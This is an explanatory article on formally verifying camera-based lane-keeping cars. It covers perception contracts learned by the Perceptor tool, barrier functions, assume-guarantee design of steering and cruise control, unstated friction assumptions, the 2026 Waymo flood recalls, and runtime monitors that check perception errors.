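In principle, the best contract would be the set of all acceptable pairs of true and estimated values. Astorga and colleagues warn that this set may be too complicated to express in any reasonable formula. They also doubt that people could write a good contract by hand, so they built a program, Perceptor, that searches for one.

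Perceptor starts with camera images for which the true distance and angle are known. It runs the network on each image and uses Gurobi, an optimisation solver, to check whether its reading preserves the invariant. If speed can vary, the reading must pass at every speed in the range. Readings that pass become positive examples.

A learning algorithm then builds the proposed contract, a decision tree that accepts every positive example and rejects every negative one. The tree's yes-or-no questions compare simple sums and differences of the percept values with constants. Gurobi searches for a combination of truth, estimate and speed for which the tree accepts the reading but the invariant breaks. If it finds one, Perceptor drops the speed, labels the remaining pair negative and has the learner build a new tree. The learner therefore receives no speeds, only a growing list of readings that fail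 at some speed. The loop ends when Gurobi finds no more such combinations.

The final check is slightly weaker than a full proof. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns a "counterexample" that the contract already excludes. Perceptor uses a second solver, Z3, to identify these false counterexamples. If only false ones remain, Perceptor accepts the contract, though Astorga and colleagues concede that they have technically not proved such contracts safe.

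Their paper prints one contract in full. It applies when the car is between 0.6 and 1.2 metres left of centre and points towards the centre by 0.10 to 0.16 radians (6° to 9°):

If y + θ + d̂ + ψ̂ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ̂ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d̂ + ψ̂ < 0.415; otherwise θ + ψ̂ < 0.132.

With perfect perception, d̂ would equal −y and ψ̂ would equal −θ, so y + d̂ is the error in the distance and θ + ψ̂ is the error in the angle. Positive errors steer this car to the left, away from the centre. If the two errors sum to less than 0.163 (mixing metres and radians, as in V), the only requirement is that the angle error be below 0.132 radians, or 7.6°. If the sum is larger, it must stay below 0.415 and a further condition applies.

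The contract does not limit errors in the other direction. Suppose the car is 0.7 metres left of centre and points 0.12 radians towards it. If perception reports the right angle and an offset of 3 metres, the reading satisfies the contract, although the offset is wrong by 2.3 metres. The car turns towards the centre more sharply than it should, but V still falls.

If perception reports 0.5 metres instead, only 20 centimetres too little, the contract rejects the reading. This reading is also harmless, because at any speed from 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second it steers the car towards the centre and V falls. The contract would even accept the same 20-centimetre error if the car were 1.2 metres from the centre, where it has less room. A valid contract must exclude every dangerous reading, but it may also exclude safe ones. The learner draws the contract's boundary using only its examples, so the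 boundary is partly arbitrary where there are gaps between them.

### Why the strictest invariant had to go

If V may never rise (ρ = 0), the proof fails close to the centre, where the car is safest. Suppose the car is perfectly aligned and 1 centimetre left of centre, but perception reports 1 centimetre right. The controller steers very slightly left, and after one step the car is about 0.2 millimetres further out. This is harmless, but V has risen, so the reading violates the invariant. Close to the centre, practically any network will sometimes report the car on the wrong side of the line.

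Hsieh and colleagues had met the same problem in 2021 and traced it to a known result in control theory, that a controller whose feedback has limited resolution cannot settle exactly on its target. They also found that where their method failed depended on how they measured error. With distance alone, it failed along the whole centre line. With |ψ + arctan(K·d/v)|, it failed along a band of states in which the car is off centre but already heading back at the controller's target angle. The measure is close to zero there, so almost any misreading increases it. The verifier's choice of invariant therefore partly determines which perception errors count as dangerous, even when the requirement on the car stays the same.

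Setting ρ to 1 allows such small rises near the centre. When Astorga and colleagues did this, the number of regions in which every training image preserved the invariant increased from 22 to 30 out of 40.

### One speed against a range of speeds

For the lane-tracking experiment, Astorga and colleagues generated 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values in a simulator. The images show straight roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn, from positions up to 1.2 metres off centre and headings up to 15° off. Perceptor searched for a separate contract in each of the 40 regions. A region is "safe" if every training image in it preserves the invariant and "unsafe" if at least one violates it. In an unsafe region, the contract has to cover the other images.

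The table gives the results for ρ = 1. With two features, the decision tree can use only the errors in distance and angle. With four, it can use the true and estimated values separately, so it can tolerate different errors in different places within a region.

| Regions | Features | Contracts found at 2.8 m/s | Time per region | Contracts found for 2.5–3.0 m/s | Time per region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
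| Safe | 2 | 30 of 30 | 72 s | 28 of 30 | 252 s |
| Safe | 4 | 26 of 30 | 97 s | 30 of 30 | 321 s |
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 of 10 | 175 s | 8 of 10 | 664 s |
| Unsafe | 4 | 7 of 10 | 100 s | 10 of 10 | 872 s |

The paper gives conflicting figures for one of these entries. With four features at constant speed, Perceptor found contracts in all 30 safe regions according to the text, but in 26 according to the results table. The table is probably right, because a later comparison gives a total of 33 out of 40 for this setting, which is 26 plus 7.

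Perceptor found 30 contracts for the range of speeds and 26 for the single speed, which seems odd because the range is the harder problem. A region that is safe at every speed from 2.5 to 3.0 is also safe at 2.8, so the 30 safe regions must be the same in both cases. A contract that holds across the range also holds at 2.8, so suitable contracts existed for the four missing regions. The paper does not explain why Perceptor failed to find them.

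The wider speed range took three to nine times as much computing time per region. With four features, every safe region remained safe. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the range runs only from 9 to 10.8 kilometres per hour. The experiment does not show whether useful contracts exist for a car that drives at speeds from walking pace to motorway speed.

Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each to test how well the contracts generalize to new images. For each reading, they compared the contract's result with a direct check of the invariant. The results matched on 99.9% of readings in safe regions. In unsafe regions, they matched on 80% of readings with two features and 89% with four.

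The simulated car is still not safe. The unsafe regions include states in which the car is near the edge of its lane and faces outwards. LaneNet often fails there, and the controller then steers the car off the road. The theorem requires the network to obey the contract in every state the car can reach, so it does not apply to the system as a whole. The experiment established which errors the controller can tolerate and where LaneNet exceeds them. A second experiment, with a farm robot that follows rows of crops at a constant 0.2 metres per second, gave similar results. With four features, Perceptor found contracts in all 25 regions, and 11 of the regions were unsafe.

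### Safe balls and tolerant controllers

Contracts developed from a simpler method. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues replace the network with an approximation that is safe by construction. In each region, they fit a linear formula that predicts the network's typical output, including any bias, from the true values. Of the readings that would break the invariant, a solver finds the one closest to this typical output. Readings within a slightly smaller distance of the typical output form a ball of safe readings.

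The remaining step is to measure the share of the real network's outputs that fall inside the ball. Hsieh and colleagues used at least 300 images per region, which gives 90% confidence that the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Near the lane centre, the share was close to zero until they replaced the requirement that V never rise with the requirement that V stay below 1.27. They also converted the result into C code and verified it together with the controller's code, which can differ from the equations in details such as how it handles division by zero.

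A ball extends equally far in all directions, but the danger usually lies on one side. In the contract above, readings that exaggerate the car's offset are harmless however large they get. A ball must stop at the nearest dangerous reading, so it also excludes most of the harmless ones on the opposite side. Astorga and colleagues compared balls with contracts at a constant 2.8 metres per second, because the older tool could not handle a range of speeds. In safe regions, the balls contained 95% of the acceptable training readings on average and 64% in the worst region. In unsafe regions, they contained 51% on average. The contracts contained practically all the acceptable readings, as their construction requires. Computing a ball took about 5 seconds per region, compared with 94 seconds for a contract with two features.

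Instead of asking which errors an existing controller tolerates, an engineer can measure the errors and then train a controller to tolerate them. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, use a statistical model that turns each reading into a set of states, which contains the true state with 95% probability. They then train a neural controller together with a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and should keep the car from crossing its edge. The central condition is:

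for all x in the set: (rate of change of h at x) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe region, where h is zero, the condition means that h must not fall, whichever state in the set is the true one. In the interior, h may fall, but only gradually. If the set for some reading is too large for any controller to meet the condition, the program collects more data around that reading and tries again.

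In a simulated lane-keeping test, 61% of drives from difficult starting positions left the safe region when the controller treated each reading as correct. Sun and colleagues report that training with the error model produced controllers that preserve safety, but the guarantee has two gaps. Training only penalises violations at sampled points, whereas the theorem requires the condition to hold everywhere. Sun and colleagues also caution that the 95% applies to each state on its own. If a controller took twenty readings per second and their errors were independent, the true state would lie in all twenty sets in only 36% of seconds. Speed was again constant, so the "for all" covers uncertainty about the car's position and angle, which perception does report, but not the hidden conditions.

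*VISION-SLS* (2026) argues that most control methods with guarantees are limited to simple systems or design the estimator and the controller separately, which rules out actions taken to see better. Contracts keep the same separation by treating the quality of perception as given, so they can't count it as a benefit when a car moves out from behind a lorry to see the lane clearly.

### Does covering every condition reject too much?

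A reading can be usable at the car's current speed and still violate the contract, because it would be dangerous at another speed in the range. The wider the range, the more often this happens. In the earlier example, the car is 1.2 metres left of centre and points 5.7° outwards. If perception gets the offset exactly right but misses the angle, then by the equations of the 2023 model, V does not rise at speeds up to about 5.6 metres per second (20 kilometres per hour), but it does at higher speeds. A contract that covers motorway speeds therefore has to reject this reading in a car park too. Allowing for skids as well would make the contract even stricter.

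A car can measure its speed, so the speed range can be split into bands, each with its own contract. In the first example, the report of 0.58 metres fails a contract for 2.5 to 3.0 metres per second but would pass one for 2.5 to 2.7. A designer can go further and add speed to the percepts, so that the contract permits larger errors at lower speeds. The learner then has to handle more variables, and the speed reading has to be trustworthy. Splitting works less well for grip, because a car that has no measure of how slippery the road is cannot select the right contract.

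The alternative is to narrow the range of conditions that the proof covers. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) automates this for an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The algorithm learns bounds on the perception error across a set of environments from sampled images. If those bounds are not enough to prove the requirement, it narrows the set of starting states and environments and learns new bounds. The process ends with either a proof for the remaining conditions or a concrete counterexample, provided that the bounds converge to the network's actual output as the set shrinks to a single environment.

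For both aircraft, Li and colleagues found conditions under which they could prove the requirement, and for the landing system they also found counterexamples. Low sun was among the conditions that could make the landing unsafe. The proofs rest on error bounds that hold for a chosen share of samples. By their formula, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence takes about 34,500 samples. Narrowing the conditions also helped Hsieh and colleagues. When they tested their approximations on two-lane roads only, the network's readings varied less, so more of them fell inside the safe balls.

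Narrowing the range of light conditions reduces the network's errors, and narrowing the speed range lets the car tolerate more error. Both make more of the network's readings acceptable, so the reply largely answers the objection mathematically, but it does so by covering fewer conditions. A contract for speeds up to 3 metres per second and skids up to 1 centimetre per step does not apply to a car that drives faster or slides further. Perception reports neither speed nor skid, so it cannot keep the car within those limits.

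## Who guarantees that speed and grip stay within the assumed limits?

Cruise control, unlike perception, can keep a car's speed within assumed limits. If it holds the speed between 15 and 30 metres per second, a proof about steering can assume that range. But cruise control also depends on steering, because a car that slides sideways while turning gains or loses forward speed. In *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016) designed the two modules so that each relies only on limits that the other keeps. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning and call the list of limits a contract. This contract binds two controllers to each other, whereas a perception contract restricts the errors of a sensor.

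### Two modules that rely on each other

Three equations show how the modules are connected. A dot marks a rate of change, y is the car's distance from the lane centre, θ its angle to the lane, u its sideways speed relative to its own axis, ω its turning rate and R the radius of the bend:

ẏ = u + v·θ

θ̇ = ω − v/R

v̇ = (F − F_drag)/m − u·ω

The speed v multiplies the heading error in the first equation and determines how fast the road turns away from the car in the second. It also appears in the equations for u and ω, where the tyres damp sideways movement less at higher speed, as in Lee's model. In the third equation, which is for the cruise control, F is the force from the wheels, m is the mass of the car, and −u·ω is the disturbance that steering causes.

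The contract for a simulated mid-size saloon contains these limits:

| Module | What it assumes about the other module | What it assumes about the outside world | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Speed from 15 to 30 m/s | The road turns by at most 0.1 rad/s | Offset up to 0.9 m, heading error up to 0.05 rad (2.9°), sideways speed up to 1 m/s, turning rate up to 0.3 rad/s |
| Cruise control | u·ω of at most 0.3 m/s² | The car in front brakes at no more than 0.25 g | Speed from 15 to 30 m/s |

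Multiplying the lane-keeping limits on sideways speed and turning rate gives exactly the disturbance assumed in the cruise control's design, 0.3 metres per second squared. This is about an eighth of the 0.25 g that the cruise control may use for braking, so the cruise control can compensate for it without much loss.

Each guarantee depends on the other, but the argument avoids circularity by following the order of time. Both sets of limits hold at the start. If either set were ever violated, there would be a first moment of violation, and until then each module would have been working under the conditions it was designed for, so neither can be the first to fail. Xu and colleagues also leave some slack by keeping the lane-keeping states strictly inside their limits.

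This approach is practical because two suppliers can build the two modules without seeing each other's code, provided the carmaker gives both the right contract.

### How a barrier function enforces a limit

A control barrier function h follows the same idea as the barrier function that Sun and colleagues trained alongside their neural controller. It is positive inside the safe set, and in every state some permitted command must satisfy

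(rate of change of h) ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant, 2 per second in the simulation. If h is 0.5, it may fall by at most 1 per second, at 0.1 by at most 0.2 per second, and at the edge, where h is zero, not at all.

For lane keeping, the controller must be able to meet the condition in every safe state, at every speed from 15 to 30 metres per second and for every permitted bend, without turning the front wheels more than 0.06 radians (3.4°). This requirement is weaker than the "for all speeds" requirement in a perception contract, because the controller knows the speed and may steer differently at 15 metres per second than at 30, as long as the safe set is the same at every speed.

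The speed range enters the proof in a form that shows what an assumption does. Let E be the rate of change of h plus γ·h under some steering rule, so that safety requires E ≥ 0. Slightly simplified, the solver has to find a polynomial s, never negative, for which

E − (30 − v)·(v − 15)·s ≥ 0

holds at all speeds. At 20 metres per second the product of the two brackets is 50, so E must be at least 50·s, which is enough for safety. At 40 metres per second the product is −250. The inequality then allows E to be as low as −250·s, and the proof says nothing about whether the car is safe. Similar terms represent the limits on the bend and on the car's own state.

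The solver shows that such an expression is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. It cannot search for the steering rule and the barrier function at the same time, because the two are multiplied together. Xu and colleagues therefore hold one fixed while improving the other, then swap, and the safe set never shrinks from one round to the next.

On the road, an ordinary controller replaces the steering rule from this search. The controller proposes a command, and a small optimisation problem finds the nearest command that satisfies the barrier condition. If the proposed command is already safe, it goes through unchanged. The problem has a closed-form solution, so a carmaker could add the barrier to an existing controller with little extra computation.

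The cruise control also has a barrier function for the distance to the car in front. The required gap is the distance driven in 1.8 seconds plus 10 centimetres, or 39.7 metres at 22 metres per second. Gentle braking at 0.25 g shortens the required gap by only 4.4 metres each second, if drag and sideways motion are ignored. If the car in front is more than 4.4 metres per second slower, the real gap shrinks faster than the required one, and a car that waits until it reaches the required gap before braking this gently will end up too close. The barrier function therefore adds a distance that depends on the speeds of both cars.

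### One simulated drive, and a missing speed limit

Xu and colleagues tested the design in CarSim, an industry simulator whose car model has 16 degrees of freedom and is much more detailed than the equations behind the proof. The car started at 18 metres per second, 65 metres behind a car travelling at 17. It sped up to its set speed of 22, slowed for the car in front, sped up again and settled at the other car's speed. The curvature of the road jumped three times during the run. Both barrier functions stayed positive throughout, and the steering and wheel forces stayed within their limits.

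This is good evidence that the simplified equations were adequate for that drive, but it was only one drive, and its target speed was well below the 30 metres per second in the contract. The controller also received the car's exact state, including the sideways speed, which Lee's camera-based controller had to infer. Xu and colleagues leave sensor errors to future work.

The contract guarantees a speed between 15 and 30 metres per second, but the cruise control's barrier function protects only the distance to the car in front, and no barrier enforces the speed range. This hardly matters at the upper limit, because the driver's set speed is 22 and the barrier can only slow the car down, but the speed can fall below the lower limit. If the car in front brakes from 22 metres per second at 0.25 g, as the contract allows, it is below 15 after 2.9 seconds. If it stays there, the car behind also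 has to drop below 15 to keep its distance, and the lane-keeping proof no longer applies to that car. One condition on the barrier function considers only front cars that drive at 15 metres per second or more, so the design seems to need the additional assumption that the car in front never drives slower than that.

Slowing down probably doesn't endanger the car. An engineer could also close the gap by extending the speed range downwards or handing over to a separate low-speed controller.

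### Nobody can promise grip

The friction coefficient does not appear in this contract. In the equations, a tyre's sideways force is proportional to the angle between the wheel and its direction of travel, with no upper limit. If a car travelling straight ahead suddenly turns its front wheels by the permitted 0.06 radians, the model gives a sideways force of 7,980 newtons, or 84% of the load on the front axle. Good tyres on a dry road can produce that force. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the front tyres can produce at most 2,860 newtons, about a third of the modelled force.

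The permitted bends also need grip. At 30 metres per second, following a road that turns by 0.1 radians per second requires a sideways acceleration of 3.0 metres per second squared. This takes a friction coefficient of at least 0.31, not counting the grip needed to correct errors. The proof therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the road is fairly grippy.

Braking and steering also share the tyres' grip, which links the two modules in a way the contract omits. For example, a car might take a bend of 200 metres' radius at 20 metres per second, with a friction coefficient of 0.3. The tyres can supply a total acceleration of 2.9 metres per second squared. The bend needs 2.0 and braking at 0.25 g needs 2.5, so the car can do either alone. Because the two accelerations act at right angles, doing both needs 3.2, and the car slides even though each module has kept to its own limits.

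Adding "the coefficient is at least 0.4" to the assumptions of both modules would be easy, but no module could guarantee it. The car can brake when it is too fast, whereas no command makes a road less slippery. What the car can control is how much grip it asks for. If a designer reserves a share k of the available grip for following the road, the highest speed in a bend is

v = √(k·μ·g·R)

The table gives this speed for k = ½. The coefficients are again assumed values, with 0.1 standing for ice.

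| Radius of the bend | μ = 0.7 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 45 m/s | 30 m/s | 17 m/s |
| 300 m | 32 m/s | 21 m/s | 12 m/s |
| 150 m | 23 m/s | 15 m/s | 9 m/s |

A cautious speed limit thus turns an assumption about grip into one about speed, which cruise control can enforce. It has three drawbacks. First, a car that cannot detect which column applies has to use the worst column its designers allow for, even on dry roads. Second, the limit for a 300-metre bend on ice is below 15 metres per second, the lowest speed the lane-keeping proof covers. Third, the car has to slow down before it reaches the slippery stretch, because braking from 30 to 15 metres per second takes 138 metres at 0.25 g and at least 344 metres on ice, where the tyres can't brake that hard.

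Leaving an assumption like this unstated may not be unusual. Li and colleagues labelled the assumptions in the 104 papers they reviewed by subject, giving some assumptions several labels. Of the 637 labels, 53.8% concerned the model, 8.5% sensing and perception, 7.1% the environment and other road users or agents, and less than 6% real-world physics. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance.

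These shares do not measure how often researchers leave an assumption out or fail to check it. An assumption about grip could also be classified under another label. For example, the claim that a tyre model without a force limit is accurate enough would probably count as model validity, which accounts for 14.3%. Li and colleagues add that page limits may explain some omissions, and that a gap in the literature may not exist in deployed systems. Still, more than half of the assumptions in the literature concern models and less than a tenth concern sensing, so a missing friction limit could easily go unnoticed.

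Their remedy is to state each condition in a testable form and report how the guarantee changes when the condition is relaxed. They cite a control method that tolerates missing sensor readings as long as no more than a set number go missing in any window of a given length, which a program can check by counting. For Xu and colleagues' design, the equivalent would be to state a minimum friction coefficient and repeat the drive on slippery roads, but the car would still have no easy way to check the coefficient while driving.

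### Writing the assumption into the operating domain

If neither module can guarantee grip, responsibility for the assumption passes to whoever decides where and when the car may drive. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems* (Reddy, Farah and colleagues, 2020) lists conditions this may include, such as the weather, the road and its surroundings, and vehicle conditions such as a minimum speed. Xu and colleagues' speed range of 15 to 30 metres per second would fit into such a description.

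To find out which conditions matter, Reddy and colleagues drove two production cars through the Dutch province of North Holland in March 2019, by day and by night and in various weather. One car had a lane-keeping system and the other only a lane-departure warning. Both detected lane markings worst at night in rain under streetlights. The lane-keeping car also drove further to the left in left-hand bends than on straight roads, and further to the left in lanes narrower than 2.5 metres than in wider ones. The researchers used such results to sort driving conditions into those with high, medium and low performance.

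The grading covers how well the cars detected the lane and where they drove in it, but does not establish how much grip they had. A designer who allows "rain" based on such a test therefore has evidence only about perception. Reddy and colleagues also warn that a system may wrongly determine that it is inside its domain and keep driving when it should hand over control.

Three international documents deal with such conditions. ISO 34503, published in 2023, standardises how to describe an operating domain, including rainfall, road surface condition and vehicle speed. A manufacturer can use it to state that a car may drive at 30 metres per second on dry roads but only at 20 in rain. Such a description is not evidence that the car is safe at those speeds.

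ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera faces low sun. Under the standard, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can cause hazardous behaviour, and evaluate how the system responds. Circumstances can act together, so high speed on a wet road can count as a triggering condition, but developers have to think of the combination themselves.

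UN Regulation No. 157 is binding in countries that apply it and covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. It originally limited such systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 from January 2023. It also requires the system to adapt its speed to conditions such as tight bends and bad weather. The right speed for a wet bend remains a matter of engineering judgement, unlike the top speed, which an inspector can check against a fixed number.

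All of this relies on conditions that people can name and observe, such as rain or standing water, but the proof requires a limit on friction. Somebody has to show that the friction coefficient never falls below that limit in permitted weather, and that the car will detect in time when the weather is no longer permitted.

### Flooded roads in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles (64 kilometres) per hour. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's recall notice to the US road-safety regulator. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a flood in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in late April, apparently in the same incident.

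The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo said the defect was that the vehicles tended to slow but not stop when a lane on a faster road might be too flooded to cross.

Perception had therefore reported the water. The form includes no estimate of its depth, which determines whether a car can get through. Slowing down is a sensible response to a slippery surface, but it does not help enough in deep water. Grip depends on the load pressing the tyres onto the road, and that load approaches zero as the car begins to float, leaving too little grip at any speed.

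As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its operating domain the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions in which its vehicles were more likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

The new limit failed within a month. During a storm in Atlanta on 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road and got stuck. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports the company's explanation that the water arrived before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before Waymo's other operational triggers could take effect. In terms of the proof, the car left its operating domain before the system meant to detect this had done so.

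Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that official alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but received no answer. A weather rule cannot exclude a flood on a sunny day, so the car has to recognise the water itself and stop. According to the recall, this behaviour was missing.

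Waymo then suspended all service in the affected places, which included six US cities by 25 May, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, called a pause the right short-term response in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. He said that in the long term a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather, because everyone else has to.

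## What does a safe drive on a dry road show about other conditions?

A car may stay in its lane throughout a slow drive on a dry road even though its perception system made errors that would have been dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet road. The car's path doesn't reveal these errors, but they remain in the log of the perception system's outputs, where a perception contract can detect some of them.

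### Two monitors for one drive

A monitor is a program that checks a running system against a condition. Astorga and colleagues compare two monitors for a lane-keeping car. One checks the invariant by testing, after each step, whether V has risen when it should not have. The result depends on the speed and grip of that drive, because both affect where the car ends up. The other monitor tests whether each pair of true and estimated values satisfies the perception contract. A pair that satisfies the contract preserves the invariant at every speed and with every skid that the environment model allows.

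On the three-lane road where LaneNet missed a line, a slow car would pass the invariant monitor and fail the contract monitor. In the earlier calculations, for example, a car was 1.2 metres left of the lane centre and perception missed its outward angle. The reported offset had to be at least 0.53 metres at 2.5 metres per second, and at least 0.64 metres for all speeds up to 3.0 metres per second. The table assumes an ideal contract, which accepts every harmless reading.

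| Reported offset | Invariant monitor at 2.5 m/s | Contract monitor for 2.5–3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | Alarm | Alarm |
| 0.58 m | No alarm | Alarm |
| 0.70 m | No alarm | No alarm |

The contract monitor detects the problem with the 0.58 reading during the slow drive, whereas the invariant monitor would detect it only on another, faster drive in which the car happened to reach the same position and perception made the same mistake.

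Learned contracts reject some harmless readings, so a contract alarm does not prove that a reading is dangerous. A pass is more informative, provided the environment model is right. If a pair satisfies the contract and V rises anyway, the model is probably wrong, perhaps because the car slid further than the model allows. The invariant monitor responds to what the car did, so it is still worth running.

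The contract monitor also covers only the conditions in the model. Astorga and colleagues use a wet road as an example of what it can cover, but their experiments did not account for skids. If the car could slide up to 1 centimetre per step, even the 0.70 reading would fail. A contract from the 2023 model therefore gives no assurance about wet roads where the car slides.

### The monitoring test of 2023

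A contract is a short series of comparisons, so checking it is fast. Astorga and colleagues' checks took 0.003 seconds on average, while the camera delivers a new frame every 0.05 seconds. They simulated 800 lane-tracking drives of 20 seconds each, or about four and a half hours of driving, which produced at least 320,000 pairs of true and estimated values.

The table shows how often the contracts agreed with a direct check of the invariant, for the strict threshold of 0 and the relaxed threshold of 1.

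| Threshold ρ | Regions | Two features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 90.44% | 91.58% |
| 0 | Unsafe | 90.72% | 53.58% |
| 1 | Safe | 99.91% | 99.89% |
| 1 | Unsafe | 79.59% | 88.57% |

Astorga and colleagues call these percentages "precision", but they are the share of all pairs that the contract classifies correctly, which most researchers call accuracy. In statistics, the precision of such a monitor would normally be the share of accepted readings that are safe.

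The difference matters because a valid contract accepts no reading that breaks the invariant. Apart from solver rounding errors, the contract's precision in the usual sense should be 100% on any data, and nearly all its mistakes should be false alarms. At twenty frames per second, an accuracy of 99.9% means a false alarm about every 50 seconds. The 88.57% result means about two false alarms per second while the car is in an unsafe region, and the 53.58% result means about nine.

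Random guessing would score 50%, so the contracts with four features and the strict invariant are almost useless as monitors in unsafe regions. Astorga and colleagues do not explain this result. One plausible reason is that the strict invariant makes the regions around the lane centre unsafe, and the controller keeps steering the car there. Harmless and forbidden readings lie very close together near the centre. A learner with four features can also draw its boundary tightly around the training examples, leaving many new harmless readings outside it.

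Another result suggests that the score depends on where the car goes on the drives. Astorga and colleagues also tested contracts with a threshold of 1 on images from evenly spread positions. In unsafe regions, the contracts scored about 96% on average with either number of features, compared with 80% and 89% on the simulated drives. The comparison is rough because the 96% is an average over regions, while the other figures may be averages over pairs.

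The test uses the same settings as the experiments at a constant 2.8 metres per second, so it apparently shows how well single-speed contracts work on new images. None of these results is for a contract that covers a range of speeds, and the test does not measure how often a contract catches an error that is harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. The paper's only evidence that a contract can catch such errors is the three-lane example.

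### The same road in the rain

Even a perfect contract for all speeds and surfaces would leave a gap. Let x be the position of the car, p the true percepts there, and h(s(x, e)) the network's estimate under environmental conditions e. A passed check on a dry road establishes

PC(p, h(s(x, dry)))

On a wet road, the car needs

PC(p, h(s(x, wet)))

The contract covers how the car responds to a given estimate under different conditions, but not how those conditions change the estimate. The theorem by Astorga and colleagues shows that the car could tolerate this particular estimate at other speeds and on other roads. In one passage they claim more than the theorem supports, writing that a passed check ensures that perception is the same under those conditions. But the image may blur at a higher speed, and it may look quite different on a wet road. Neither the car's speed nor the weather varied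 in the training images for the contracts.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how water on the road can mislead a lane detector. Reflected sunlight can hide the markings completely, and reflections of white or yellow streetlights have the same colours as lane paint. The team simulated scenes with and without 14 kinds of disturbance, including reflections, shadows and tyre marks. On average, the disturbances reduced the accuracy of lane detectors by 5.27%.

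An average like this does not show whether a car would leave its lane, because many slightly worse readings can produce the same figure as a few disastrous ones. Pairs of images like these could help a verifier find out. The verifier could photograph the same position in dry and wet conditions, run both images through the network and check both estimates against the contract. This check would cover only the disturbances somebody had thought to simulate.

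Production cars have related problems. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025) collected more than 130 hours of data for *OpenLKA*, largely from lane-keeping systems on the US market, and found that these systems worked less well when lane markings were faint or contrasted poorly with the pavement.

Safety in good driving conditions may not carry over to other conditions. The clearest evidence comes from simulations by Miao and colleagues, which tested the same perception system on three roads with three steering controllers. All nine combinations were safe under clear skies, but perception errors made all 45 drives unsafe when the combinations were repeated in five kinds of rain and fog. A contract monitor could have approved every estimate in the nine clear drives without giving any warning about the other 45. Miao and colleagues chose extreme weather on purpose, so the result does not show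 how common such failures are.

A slow, dry drive also leaves out many positions. A car that stays near the lane centre never takes pictures from the edge of the lane facing outwards, a position in which LaneNet often fails. A skid could put the car there, and the log of the safe drive would contain no estimates from that position to check.

### Ordinary cars do not know the truth

Both monitors need the car's true distance from the lane centre and its true angle to the lane. Astorga and colleagues therefore restrict monitoring to special environments where engineers can measure or infer these values, for example with enough position sensors.

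The measurements have to be accurate. In the example above, the contract rejects a reported offset of 0.58 metres because the true angle of 0.10 radians requires at least 0.64. If the reference sensor measures the angle as 0.09 radians, an error of about half a degree, the minimum falls to just under 0.58 metres and the monitor accepts the dangerous reading.

*Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little an ordinary car reveals. Many cars display whether they currently detect the lane markings. The researchers wanted to know how reliable this display is, but nobody had recorded, second by second, whether the markings were really hard to perceive. They had three imperfect signals: the display, the confidence of a separate vision system viewing the same road, and the driver's steering force.

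The statistical model infers how reliable each signal is from how often the three agree. Three yes-or-no signals can form eight patterns, and because the patterns' shares add up to 100%, the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: how often perception conditions are poor, how often each signal is correct when they are poor, and how often each is correct when they are good. The method assumes that the signals' errors are independent given the true condition. Two cameras facing the same wet road may well fail together, which would distort the estimates.

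The data came from 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 production car models. According to the statistical model, the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which perception was degraded, while the separate vision system reported 80%. In some seconds, the display showed the lane as detected although the vision system had low confidence and the driver was not in control. In the three seconds that followed, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more than it did when the display and the vision system agreed.

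Even if the display were always right, it would show only whether the car detects the lane. Checking the contract requires knowing by how many centimetres and degrees the estimate is wrong.

### From one estimate to all possible truths

While driving, a car knows the estimate but not the truth. The correction program by Miao and colleagues therefore works backwards from the estimate.

Their contract M assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of possible estimates, which should contain everything the network might output there. The preimage M⁻¹(y) is the set of all states that are compatible with an estimate y:

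M⁻¹(y) = { x such that y is in M(x) }

Suppose that the reported offset is never wrong by more than 0.4 metres, and that perception places the car 0.3 metres left of the lane centre. The car could be anywhere from 0.1 metres right of the centre to 0.7 metres left. The controller responds as if the car were 0.7 metres left, the riskiest position because it is closest to the edge of the lane. With the Stanley rule at 2.8 metres per second and a car parallel to the lane, it steers by 6.4° instead of the 2.8° that the reported offset would give. If the true offset is 0.5 metres, the correct angle is 4.6°, so the car returns to the centre a little too sharply instead of too slowly.

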